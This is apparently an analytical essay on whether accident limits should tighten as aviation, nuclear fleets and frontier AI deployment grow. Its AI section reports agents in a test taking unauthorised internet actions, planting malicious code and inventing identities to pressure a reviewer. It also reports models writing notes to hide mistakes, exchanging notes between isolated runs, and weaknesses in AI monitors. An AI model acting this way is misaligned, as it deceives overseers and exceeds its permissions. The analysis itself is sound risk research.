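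They also want regulators to compare a reactor with whatever would otherwise supply the energy. They cite death rates, including deaths from pollution and accidents, of 0.03 per terawatt-hour for nuclear power, 2.8 for gas and 25 for coal. At those rates, a 1,000-megawatt plant running all year would cause about 0.3 deaths if it were nuclear, 25 if it burned gas and 216 if it burned coal. If strict limits delay a reactor and a gas plant runs instead, the limits can increase deaths. However, the nuclear figure comes from existing plants and doesn't measure the safety of an untested microreactor.

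A site limit protects neighbours from the combined risk of several reactors, but Harwood and Khouaja point out that an old plant may already have used up the site's "risk budget". The operator then couldn't add even a much safer reactor there, but could build the same reactor beside a chemical plant that poses a greater danger. A company could also spread its reactors over more sites, which would lower the risk at each site without lowering the total.

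A dose limit at the fence restricts how bad an accident may be, but not how often one may happen. Western Europe's objective of avoiding evacuation beyond a plant's immediate surroundings works similarly. This objective should be easier to meet with a small reactor, and the number of reactors doesn't affect whether each one meets it.

### Several reactors on one site

Nearly 80% of nuclear sites already have more than one reactor, but safety analysts still tend to think about one reactor at a time, according to an IAEA specialist quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's report on an NRC conference. That approach will be harder to justify at small modular plants, where operators may run six or 12 reactors from one control room.

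Two reactors that each have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year will both suffer core damage in the same year about once in 10 billion years if they fail independently. If instead one in ten accidents at either reactor also damages the other, this happens once in a million years, or 10,000 times as often. The total number of accidents barely changes, but some of them are twice as large.

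The NRC studied a real site with two reactors and found that accidents at both were always less frequent than accidents at one. The size of the difference depended on the connections between the reactors. An earthquake can damage both, and both may need the same pumps or staff at the same time. Shared equipment can also help, since one reactor may be able to use the other's spare pump.

An assessment of a single module misses two problems. The first is that analysts have little evidence on how often larger groups of components fail together. One speaker said that an industry database contained only about 100 relevant events, too few to estimate the rate for groups of five, six or seven. The second is that several small releases, each below the legal limit, can add up over time, which worried another speaker.

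### What American rules require

In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also ordered it to create a process for "high-volume licensing" of microreactors and modular reactors.

The NRC's new rules for reactors of any type, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants propose their own measure of overall risk and a goal for it, and that their risk assessments should cover effects between modules. The NRC's staff had wanted every applicant to meet the health objectives of 1986, but the commissioners refused. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) reports that one commissioner wanted to let applicants choose among those objectives, core damage frequency, release frequency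 and a new measure. An applicant could presumably propose a limit for a whole fleet, but neither Campbell nor White describes any requirement to do so.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a further set of rules, Part 57, meant for mass deployment. A company could apply for any number of operating licences for essentially the same design, at particular sites or within a large region. The commission might then allow a reactor to operate within days of someone choosing its site.

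To qualify, a design has to pass two tests:

- In an accident at least as bad as a broad range of those it must withstand, nobody outside the restricted area receives more than 10 millisieverts.
- The reactor contains no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

The proposed text, quoted in Devanney's *Part 57*, applies the 10-tonne limit to each reactor separately, so a plant with 12 reactors could contain up to 120 tonnes. The limit would also admit reactors that few people would call micro. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, it includes NuScale's power module but excludes the BWRX-300.

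Neither test depends on the number of reactors or sets a maximum accident frequency. The number does appear in the NRC's economic analysis, which estimates net savings of $3.8 billion to $11.8 billion for the industry and the agency, and more if more companies apply. But Part 53, Part 57 and the executive order do not appear to limit the total risk of a fleet.

The NRC kept some control over how many reactors are built. It considered a general licence that would cover whole reactors automatically, but concluded that the law allows this only for components. It therefore still has to make a licensing decision for each reactor, which Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) calls an important obstacle to fleets. This also means the NRC could stop licensing a design if the first units performed badly.

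The executive order required the NRC to finalize Part 57 by 23 November 2026, a deadline it seems to have missed. That day it instead published guidance on reusing government approvals of demonstration reactors (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI*, 2026). By then it had also finished new hearing rules with strict deadlines, which apply to cases announced from 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

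### Do small consequences justify looser rules?

The Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power, thinks rules for large reactors can add cost and delay to small ones without making them safer. Part 57, for example, would not require a fixed emergency planning zone, because to qualify, an applicant must already have shown that the radiation dose outside would be low. An NRC official told Power Magazine, in *NRC Unveils Part 57*, that the risk from these reactors would be closer to that of research and test reactors, many of which operate at universities.

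At the cancer risk Harwood and Khouaja use, a dose of 10 millisieverts gives a person about a 1 in 1,800 chance of dying of cancer caused by it. If 1,000 microreactors of 5 megawatts were built in towns and each had an accident once in 10,000 years, ten times the usual target frequency for new reactors, the fleet would average one accident every ten years. If each accident gave 10,000 people an average of 1 millisievert, it would eventually cause 0.55 deaths, so the fleet would cause about one death every 18 years. Gas plants producing the same electricity would cause about 120 deaths a year, at the rate cited earlier.

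If the dose limit holds, even a large fleet with frequent accidents would add little to the number of deaths. Suppose instead that one accident in 100 exceeds the limit, with doses 100 times higher. Expected deaths would only double, but about once in 1,000 years the people of a town would receive an average dose of 100 millisieverts and probably have to evacuate. The case for looser rules is therefore strong when judged by expected deaths, but weaker when judged by disruption and public confidence.

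It also depends on who decides which accidents are possible. Under the proposal, an applicant may calculate the dose for the worst accident it considers credible and exclude physically unrealistic ones, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). A new design has little operating experience that could help correct a mistake in this choice.

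### Neighbours, staff and shared defects

In June 2026 the attorneys general of nine states, including New Mexico and California, and the District of Columbia asked the NRC to reconsider Part 57. In their *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), they object to mass-producing "experimental" designs under weaker review. Applicants could choose many of their own definitions and quality standards, while the states' residents and emergency workers would deal with any radioactive release.

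This is more serious when reactors are built near more people. The Nuclear Energy Institute's business model was for remote places, but the proposed rule would allow reactors within population centres, according to *Proposed Part 57*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of it. A release that exposes 10,000 people causes 100 times as many expected deaths as one that gives the same average dose to 100 people at a mine. The dose limit partly meets the objection because it protects the closest neighbour in either place, but it stays the same however many neighbours there are. A limit on the total dose to everyone nearby would be a useful addition.

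Staffing is another concern, because Part 57 would allow remote and autonomous operation, and the NRC doesn't expect to station full-time inspectors at these reactors. The argument for this is that a reactor that stays safe without human action needs fewer people. But the Breakthrough Institute, which generally favours the rule, wants the NRC to explain what would replace resident inspectors and how operators would detect problems from a distance. A single remote control centre could also cause problems at many reactors at once.

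FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* describes plans to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs at the NRC, and one commissioner told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced staff. Thousands of reactors would give the remaining inspectors much more to do.

The hardest problem for a fleet of identical reactors is a manufacturing or design defect that they all share. Suppose 1,000 reactors each have a target core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, but there is a 1% chance that a hidden defect raises the frequency to 1 in 1,000 for all of them. The fleet then has a 99% chance of averaging one accident every 100 years and a 1% chance of averaging one every year. The expected number is about 0.02 accidents a year, twice what it would be if every reactor were certain to meet the target.

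A stricter target for each reactor helps little here. Making defect-free reactors ten times safer lowers the expected number of accidents only to about 0.011 a year, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the defect. Splitting the fleet among ten different designs, each with its own 1% chance of a defect, leaves the expected number at 0.02 a year. The chance that at least one design is defective rises to nearly 10%, but a defective design then causes an accident every ten years instead of every year.

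Supporters of standard designs can reply that a large fleet finds its defects sooner and can use the same repair on every reactor. With a defect this serious, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have its first accident after about a year, and a fleet of ten after about 100 years. Part 57 would let operators make some changes already approved for the manufacturer without each applying separately. The attorneys general fear that the rule would instead protect approved designs from later challenges and weaken requirements to correct defects.

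Repairing the whole fleet may also require shutting it down, which could endanger a remote town that depends on its reactor for heat.

A regulator could instead let a small number of reactors run before licensing the rest. Fifty reactors running for five years would have only about a 22% chance of revealing the defect through an accident, so inspectors would have to look for smaller signs, such as cracks, leaks and failed sensors, which should be much more common than core damage. The regulator could then permit more reactors as the evidence improves, while keeping the target for each one the same.

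## Is holding total accidents constant the right aim?

The constant-total rule requires each flight or reactor to become safer as their number grows. Its supporters argue that the public reacts to accidents rather than accident rates, that one accident can stop a whole industry, and that money can't make up for some kinds of harm. Critics reply that extra flights also have benefits, and that a passenger is usually no worse off because more people fly. Which side is right depends mostly on how the cost of safety changes as an activity grows, and on whether an accident does more harm in a larger industry.

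### What frightens people

There is better evidence that people react to single large accidents than that they react to the number of accidents, which is what Lundberg and Weinberg both assumed. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* describes psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's idea of "dread risk", a fear of many deaths at once. Many people refuse to fly after a major crash, but deaths on the road, which add up slowly, don't cause the same dread. Nearly 43,000 people died on American roads in 2004 and 13 on commercial flights, according to Miller's *FAA*, an Associated Press report. If the yearly total determined people's fear, they would be far more afraid of driving.

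This supports a limit on the number of disasters more than a limit on all accidents. Most aircraft accidents kill nobody, and few people would notice 20 more of them a year.

Fear of disasters can also kill people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Gigerenzer calculated that the extra road deaths exceeded the 266 deaths on the four hijacked aircraft. Estimates for the last three months of 2001 alone range from about 350 to 1,000. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, in *9/11, Act II*, later found that the increase varied between regions. An ordinary crash probably has a much smaller effect than a terrorist attack, but preventing a crash still has a benefit beyond saving the people who would have died in it.

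### Care and activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes between how carefully people do something and how often they do it. A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. In the simplest model in Shavell (2005), *Liability for Accidents*, each trip requires spending x on care and has a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. If b(z) is the benefit of making z trips, the net benefit to society is

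b(z) − z × (x + p(x)h).

The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm per trip. This sum does not depend on the number of trips, z, so drivers should be equally careful whether they make ten trips or a thousand. One more trip is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds x + p(x)h.

The best argument against the constant-total rule is that if passengers value an extra flight at more than its full cost, including the expected harm, society gains from the flight even though the expected number of accidents rises.

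However, companies don't always pay the full cost of their accidents. Under a negligence rule, people who have taken enough care don't pay for the accidents that still happen. Shavell concludes that they will do too much of the activity, for instance by going for a drive "on a mere whim". A per-unit target can have a similar effect. If an airline meets the target and doesn't have to pay for its remaining accidents, its fares will be too low and it will sell too many flights.

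Under *strict liability*, companies pay for every accident they cause, however careful they were, so their prices include the expected harm. When an industry grows too much because it doesn't pay for its accidents, strict liability addresses the problem more directly than a tighter target does. In the simple model, a tighter target would make airlines spend more on each flight's safety than the added safety is worth, and ticket prices would still leave out the harm from the remaining accidents.

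But courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. An activity could therefore escape strict liability as it becomes common, which is also when it causes the most accidents. Shavell (2018) considers this restriction wrong in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

A constant accident rate is easier to defend when the victims are passengers than when they are a reactor's neighbours. Passengers who know the risk can take it into account when they buy a ticket. People who live beside a reactor haven't bought anything from its owner and can avoid the risk only by moving.

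Liability also works poorly when money cannot compensate the victim. In Shavell's example, restaurant customers who underestimate the risk of fatal food poisoning would accept more risk than they really want, even under strict liability. This is a good reason for safety rules, but not for keeping deaths at last year's number.

### When the best rate depends on growth

The simple model assumes that the cost of care and the expected harm both rise in proportion to activity. According to *A revised model of unilateral accidents* (2009), the right level of care is independent of activity only "under very restrictive assumptions". In general, a regulator has to work out the right levels of care and activity together.

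The imaginary air transport system has 20 million flights and 20 accidents a year. Suppose each accident does $400 million of harm, and each halving of the accident rate costs $300 per flight, or $6 billion a year. Cutting accidents from 20 to 10 would then avoid only $4 billion of harm a year, so it would not be worth the cost.

Then traffic doubles, and at the old rate there are 40 accidents a year. Halving the rate would now avoid $8 billion of harm, but it would cost $12 billion because there are twice as many flights to make safer. The best rate is still one accident per million flights. Under the constant-total rule, the country would spend $600 million on each avoided accident, although an accident does only $400 million of harm.

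The table compares this case with three others, all at 40 million flights a year:

| Case | Accidents a year without further safety work | Cost of halving them | Harm avoided by halving them | Best number of accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and harm grow in proportion to flights | 40 | $12 billion | $8 billion | 40 |
| Safety is a fixed design cost | 40 | $6 billion | $8 billion | 20 |
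| Each accident stops the whole fleet | 40 | $12 billion | $16 billion | 20 |
| All accidents are collisions | 80 | $12 billion | $16 billion | 40 |

In every row, a further halving would cost more than it saves.

**Fixed design costs.** Some safety measures cost the same however many flights there are. A company that has written better software for one aircraft can install it on a thousand at little extra cost. Tabbach (2008) calls a precaution "perfectly durable" if its cost doesn't depend on the level of activity. In the second row, halving the rate still costs $6 billion a year after traffic has doubled, but is now worthwhile. The best number of accidents is 20, as the constant-total rule requires.

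This exact result requires each halving to cost the same. If each one costs twice as much as the one before, the best rate falls by only 29% when traffic doubles, and total accidents rise by 41%. Many safety costs, such as maintenance and pilot training, also grow with the number of aircraft or flights.

The harm from each accident can grow with the industry, because one bad accident can shut down a whole fleet, as Weinberg feared. A shutdown of 1,000 aircraft costs about ten times as much as a shutdown of 100. In the third row, each accident does $800 million of harm because it stops twice as many flights. The best total number of accidents is again 20, even though safety costs grow with traffic. If only part of the harm comes from shutdowns, the best total lies between 20 and 40.

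**Collisions** are an exception to the argument that a passenger's risk doesn't depend on how many others fly. Doubling the number of flights in the same airspace quadruples collisions unless protection improves. In Shavell's model of drivers and pedestrians, expected accidents likewise rise with the product of how much people drive and how much they walk. Halving the collisions in the fourth row is worthwhile, but it only returns the rate per flight to its old level. Accidents between two units therefore justify better protection for each encounter, but they don't necessarily justify holding total accidents constant.

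The same formula covers all four cases. If F is the yearly cost of one halving and H is the harm per accident,

best number of accidents a year = F / (0.69 × H).

The formula contains 0.69 because a halving equals about 69 successive cuts of 1%. Each cut costs about F/69 and avoids 1% of the yearly harm, and a regulator should continue until a cut costs as much as the harm it avoids. With F at $6 billion and H at $400 million, the formula gives about 22 accidents. The table has 20 because it allows only whole halvings. The best total stays constant if F and H grow at the same rate or not at all.

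Growth can also make safety cheaper. An industry that flies more learns more about what causes accidents and has more money for research. If experience halves F, the best number of accidents halves too. The lower cost of safety then justifies the tighter limit, rather than growth itself, and a regulator can't be sure that costs will fall as quickly as traffic grows. People may also be willing to pay more to avoid a death as they become richer. This increases H and can justify a tighter limit even if traffic doesn't grow.

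### The starting total is an accident of history

The formula's total depends on costs and harm, whereas Europe's air traffic target was based on the number of accidents from 1988 to 1999. If the imaginary system had started with 60 accidents a year, holding the total there would have ruled out improvements worth their cost, while holding it at a starting total of five would have cost far more than the harm it avoided.

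A regulator can reply that it rarely knows F or H but does know roughly how many accidents the public has put up with. Other starting points are also partly arbitrary. *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018) reports that many people in the American industry thought the health objectives should let a reactor add 1% to a neighbour's other risks instead of 0.1%. Korea also uses 0.1%. Deaths from other cancers are becoming more common there, so the permitted cancer risk from reactors is rising too, although nobody has decided to allow more dangerous reactors.

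A historical total is therefore a reasonable starting point for a regulator with no better information, provided the regulator revises it after learning more about costs and harm.

### When a safety rule makes people drive

American airlines let parents hold children under two on their laps. A child would be safer in a restraint, but the parents would have to buy another ticket. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimated the consequences of making restraints compulsory:

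1. Travel costs would rise by an average of 45% for these families.
2. A third of families would drive instead on trips of up to 500 miles, and fewer on longer trips. Overall, about 14% would switch.
3. They would drive an extra 6.4 billion miles in ten years.
4. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, this would cause about 72 deaths.

In return, the rule would save at most about one infant. The FAA had found only three deaths in 32 years that restraints would have prevented, the last in 1994.

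Outside the agency, Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) reached a similar conclusion with much smaller numbers. In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems*, they estimated that the rule would save about four children in ten years, but would cause a net increase in deaths if more than 5% to 10% of families switched to driving. With the FAA's figure of 14% switching, they would get a net increase of about seven deaths in ten years instead of 72. Their figure is lower because they assumed shorter drives and fewer deaths per mile, and subtracted the air crash deaths that these families would avoid. Even if nobody switched, an extra $200 per round trip would cost about $1.3 billion for each death prevented.

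The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and wanted the rule, objected that nobody had good data on how many families would drive. Its *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) looked instead at 1981, 1991 and 2001, when air travel fell. Road deaths fell in all three years. Vehicle deaths among children under five also fell, from 539 in 2000 to 472 in 2002.

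The NTSB was right that the FAA's diversion rates were guesses, but its own test was too crude to settle the matter. The FAA expected about seven extra deaths a year, far too few to detect among tens of thousands of road deaths that also rise and fall for other reasons. Better use of car seats probably explains much of the fall in children's deaths. The FAA decided against the rule in 2005.

This case is a poor guide to how a constant-total rule would affect air fares. The restraint rule would have put its whole cost on a small group of families, many of whom could easily drive. In the numerical example, halving the accident rate costs $300 per flight, or $3 per passenger on a flight with 100 people, and hardly anyone would drive to save $3.

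The objection is more serious for reactors if a stricter limit delays construction. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor must have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year instead of 1 in 10,000. Over 60 years, this avoids 0.0054 expected accidents. If an accident eventually kills 10,000 people, the stricter limit saves 54 lives. At the death rates that Harwood and Khouaja cite, a gas plant that runs in the reactor's place causes about 25 deaths a year, and a coal plant about 216. The stricter limit therefore saves lives on balance if it delays the reactor by less than about two years when gas is the alternative, or three months when coal is. If the alternative is as safe as nuclear power, a delay costs no extra lives. (This comparison leaves out evacuation and lost land, which favour the stricter limit.)

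### Old units and new ones

Holding the total constant may be impossible if only new units have to become safer. If the old reactors already use up the permitted total, every new reactor would have to be perfectly safe. In the earlier example of 400 old reactors and 800 much safer new ones, the new ones add 20% to the total risk. To offset this, owners would have to reduce the risk of the old reactors by a fifth or close 80 of them.

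A company that wants to build a reactor can fairly complain that the old reactors have used up the allowed total of accidents only because they came first. Stricter limits for new reactors also protect the old ones from competition. If new reactors become too expensive, owners may keep the old ones running longer, which could increase the total risk.

The owners of old reactors can reply that they followed the rules of their time, and that a retrofit usually costs more than the same improvement in a new design and has fewer years to pay off. But because an old reactor is more dangerous, the same percentage improvement prevents more accidents. Suppose that an improvement costs $60 million and halves the risk of any reactor:

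| | Old reactor, 10 years left | New reactor, 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency before the improvement | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected accidents avoided over its remaining life | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| Cost per avoided accident | $120 billion | $200 billion |

The retrofit is the better choice here unless it costs more than about 1.7 times as much as improving the new reactor. If the old reactor had only five years left, retrofitting it would avoid 0.00025 accidents, and improving the new one would be the better choice even at the same price. Tightening the limit only for new units therefore makes most sense when the old ones will soon retire or are very hard to improve.

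Retrofits can also harm people directly. The IAEA notes that more inspection and maintenance make an accident less likely but can expose workers to more radiation in normal operation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends weighting workers' doses the same as doses to the public.

A company that wants to build a new reactor could keep the total constant by paying for improvements at an old reactor, even one it doesn't own, wherever they are cheapest. The old reactor's neighbours would become safer, but the new reactor's neighbours would still face an added risk. A regulator would therefore also need a limit on individual risk, which the commission recommends partly to prevent such inequity.

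## What is the unit of activity for frontier AI, and does risk grow with it?

The unit of activity is the flight hour in aviation and the reactor-year in nuclear power, but *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has no agreed unit. Choosing one is difficult because the hazards grow in different ways. Accidents caused by AI agents probably rise with the amount of work the agents do, while the chance that someone steals a model hardly depends on how many people use it.

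Suppose people have a billion sessions a day with AI models, and one session in a trillion leads to a catastrophe. This rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The expected number is

1,000,000,000 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.37 catastrophes a year.

If the number of sessions grows tenfold and the rate per session stays the same, the expected number of catastrophes rises to 3.7 a year. The chance of at least one in a given year rises from about 31% to 97%.

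A billion sessions a day is also an assumption, but a plausible one. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (IT之家, 2026), so a billion sessions a day would mean about six a week per user. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so the number grew twelvefold in about three years. At 3.6% a year, air traffic would take 70 years to grow that much.

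### Models, sessions, hours or people

Suppose one developer serves all these sessions with a single model, and sessions then grow tenfold while the number of users stays the same. The table shows the rate of catastrophes in four units. In the last column, the developer spreads the sessions equally over ten models that are no safer than the first.

| Unit | Before growth | Ten times the sessions, one model | Ten times the sessions, ten models |
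|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| User, per year | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 330 million |
| Model-year | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| Developer, per year | 0.37 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

A limit per session would allow all of this growth. A limit per model-year would allow it only if the developer used more models, the loophole EUROCONTROL warned about when imagining someone dividing an air traffic system into many parts. A limit per developer would close that loophole, but the total could still rise if more companies entered the market.

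If a safety limit applies to each model over its whole service life, the number of accidents it allows per year depends on how often developers replace their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If a company released models twice as often and the limit for each stayed the same, the company would be allowed twice as many accidents a year.

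Users are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of future growth. It cannot grow tenfold from 1.2 billion, because there are only about 8 billion people, so most further growth has to come from heavier use. The published counts are also hard to add up. Google and Meta each report at least a billion monthly users, and TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that monthly figures are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones. Anyone who uses all three services would also be counted three times.

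Sessions vary widely. When Anthropic classified sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, the categories ranged from understanding an existing system to directing other *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. For agents, hours are a better measure than sessions, but the amount of work done in an hour also varies. If an agent becomes twice as fast and has the same accident rate per task, its accident rate per hour doubles. A regulator could instead count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but a thousand tokens of poetry are less dangerous than a thousand tokens of commands to a bank's computers.

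### Misuse by individuals

The number of attacks that people carry out with AI depends on how many users want to cause serious harm and how often a model helps them succeed. If one user in 10 million wants to cause such harm (another invented figure), 1.2 billion users include 120 such people and 1.6 billion include 160, so misuse grows in proportion to the number of users.

Risk may well grow more slowly than the number of users, because almost anyone can already open an account. People determined to use AI for an attack probably have one already, so the next 400 million users may include few of them. A more capable model could increase the danger much more, even if nobody new signs up.

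Risk also depends on the number of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, treats capability as something that varies with how much computing a model may use, rather than as a single score. AISI notes that running several attempts in parallel raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Cheaper computing can therefore increase misuse even if the users stay the same. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a safeguard that stops the first may stop them all, and a trick that gets past it once will probably work again for anyone who learns it.

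*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that AI companies' safety frameworks focus more on misuse than aviation does. A rate per session is less meaningful for misuse because attackers can choose the least protected model, whereas bad weather affects aircraft regardless of how safe they are. If one developer halves the misuse rate of its own model, some attackers may move to another model, so total misuse would fall by less than half.

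### Accidents by autonomous agents

Accidents by agents should rise roughly in proportion to agent-hours if the agents' tasks and permissions stay the same, but permissions are changing too. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that a model that departs from its instructions becomes more dangerous when developers give it access to browsers, cloud services and company files. According to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), OpenAI extended its personal agent, Dots, to more subscribers in December 2026. Dots can work on its own with a computer and connected apps, so an ordinary subscriber can now add many agent-hours without having more conversations.

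Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about its own AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. That is about 22 million agent-hours in the month, twice the hours aircraft flew over 33 European countries in all of 2003.

An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. If all of these came from the same platform, the monitor blocked about one action per 1,000 agent-hours. Some blocked actions may have been harmless, and the monitor may have missed harmful ones, so this isn't an accident rate.

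Accidents could also grow faster than agent-hours if people can't keep up with checking. Each week, a second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. If Anthropic ran ten times as many agents and its staff still examined 50 cases a week, they would see one in 20,000 flagged records instead of one in 2,000. Similarly, collisions could grow faster than flights if air traffic controllers were overloaded.

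The rate of bad behaviour can fall quickly as well. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one case, models wrote summaries of their work so they could continue it later, and included instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*.

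An eightfold fall would offset the eightfold growth in ChatGPT's weekly users over about two years. But these percentages come from training rather than ordinary use and include only what OpenAI detected. OpenAI also warned that its reports describe single instances and do not show how often models misbehave (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026).

### Ten test runs out of 122

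A test in July 2026 produced what looks like an accident rate for agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents from seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

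If 8% of a billion daily sessions went this way, there would be about 80 million such cases a day. AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and there are several reasons why the rate doesn't carry over:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.
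- The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions wrongly implied that it had no solution within the rules. (Some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions.)
- Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive people or to use the internet only for downloading tools.
- The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

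The average also depends on which models AISI tested most. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 in which AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, or 3% of its 35 runs. The other five models had none in a combined 44 runs, but by the rule of three their true rate could still be almost 7%. The test provides good evidence that agents can behave this way but almost none about how often they do so in normal use.

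### Agents that affect one another

Thirty thousand agents form about 450 million pairs, and 60,000 form about 1.8 billion. If any two agents could cause an accident together, doubling their number would quadruple these accidents, as with aircraft in the same airspace. But most agents never interact. If the 30,000 work in separate groups of ten, only 135,000 pairs can interact, and doubling the number of groups only doubles the pairs.

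However, the separation has to work. OpenAI found that models in training had used an internal file store to exchange notes between supposedly separate runs. Mediafax reports that the company is concerned these exchanges could undermine the assumption that training and test examples are independent. In another case, agents working on the same spreadsheet could not open each other's files, so they uploaded the spreadsheet to a public website. One shared website can connect thousands of agents, and the number of accidents involving whole groups could grow even faster than the number of pairs.

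Developers also have good reasons to let agents communicate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on a problem in AI safety research and shared their findings in a common forum. They closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 agent-hours, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Isolating agents completely would make such accidents rarer, but developers would lose this benefit.

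### Theft and open release

A thief needs to copy a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, only once. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 1% chance of losing a model in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 5%, whether people use the models a billion or ten billion times a day. More use can raise the chance indirectly, for example if a developer stores the weights in more data centres. For theft, the natural unit is a developer-year, or a year in which one site holds a copy.

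If a model's weights are stolen, the developer can no longer count sessions, block dangerous requests or withdraw the model. The same is true if the developer chooses to publish the weights. The Frontier Model Forum lists potential irreversibility among the features that set extreme AI risks apart.

Open models also limit what a developer can achieve by restricting its own service. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the best open models four months behind the best closed ones as of May 2026. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open model may have it a few months later, with no monitoring and no record of how much people use it.

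### The same flaw in every copy

Copies of one AI model are less independent than aircraft or reactors of one type. Reactors of the same design have separate pumps, pipes and staff, which wear out or make mistakes at different times. But copies of a model have exactly the same weights, so a request that makes one fail will often make another fail too. The copies still behave somewhat differently in use, because they receive different instructions and tools and usually generate text partly at random.

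METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. This shows that agents' failures can be correlated, although these agents had also exchanged messages, which may help explain why they acted together.

When all copies of a model share a flaw, how the harm grows with use depends on what triggers the flaw. If the trigger is a rare request, say one in a trillion, and the failure harms only the person who made it, failures rise in proportion to the number of sessions. If the trigger is an outside event, such as hidden instructions appearing on a popular web page, more copies make the event larger but not more frequent, as with a faulty part shared by a whole fleet. In AISI's test, an agent tried to plant hidden instructions where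 other AI systems might find them.

Correlated failures also weaken safeguards in which one AI system checks another. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one in 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. If their failures are independent, a mistake gets through once in a million tasks. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misses one in ten of the agent's mistakes because it has the same blind spot, a mistake gets through about once in 10,000 tasks, a hundred times as often. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

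Heavy use is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule of three, it takes 3 trillion sessions without a catastrophe to support a claim of at most one per trillion. That takes about eight years at a billion sessions a day, and only ten months at ten billion. But as with identical reactors, a clean record provides little evidence about a shared flaw that nothing has triggered yet, or about the next model, which may replace the current one long before eight years have passed.

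Unlike airlines and reactor owners, AI developers who find a flaw in a model that runs on their own computers may be able to correct it for every user within hours, without recalling any equipment. A faulty update can also reach every user that quickly.

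## Should risk limits per AI model tighten as deployment scales?

AI developers have set few numerical limits like aviation's one in a billion per flight hour, so there are few to tighten as deployment grows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that frontier AI companies more often specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards.

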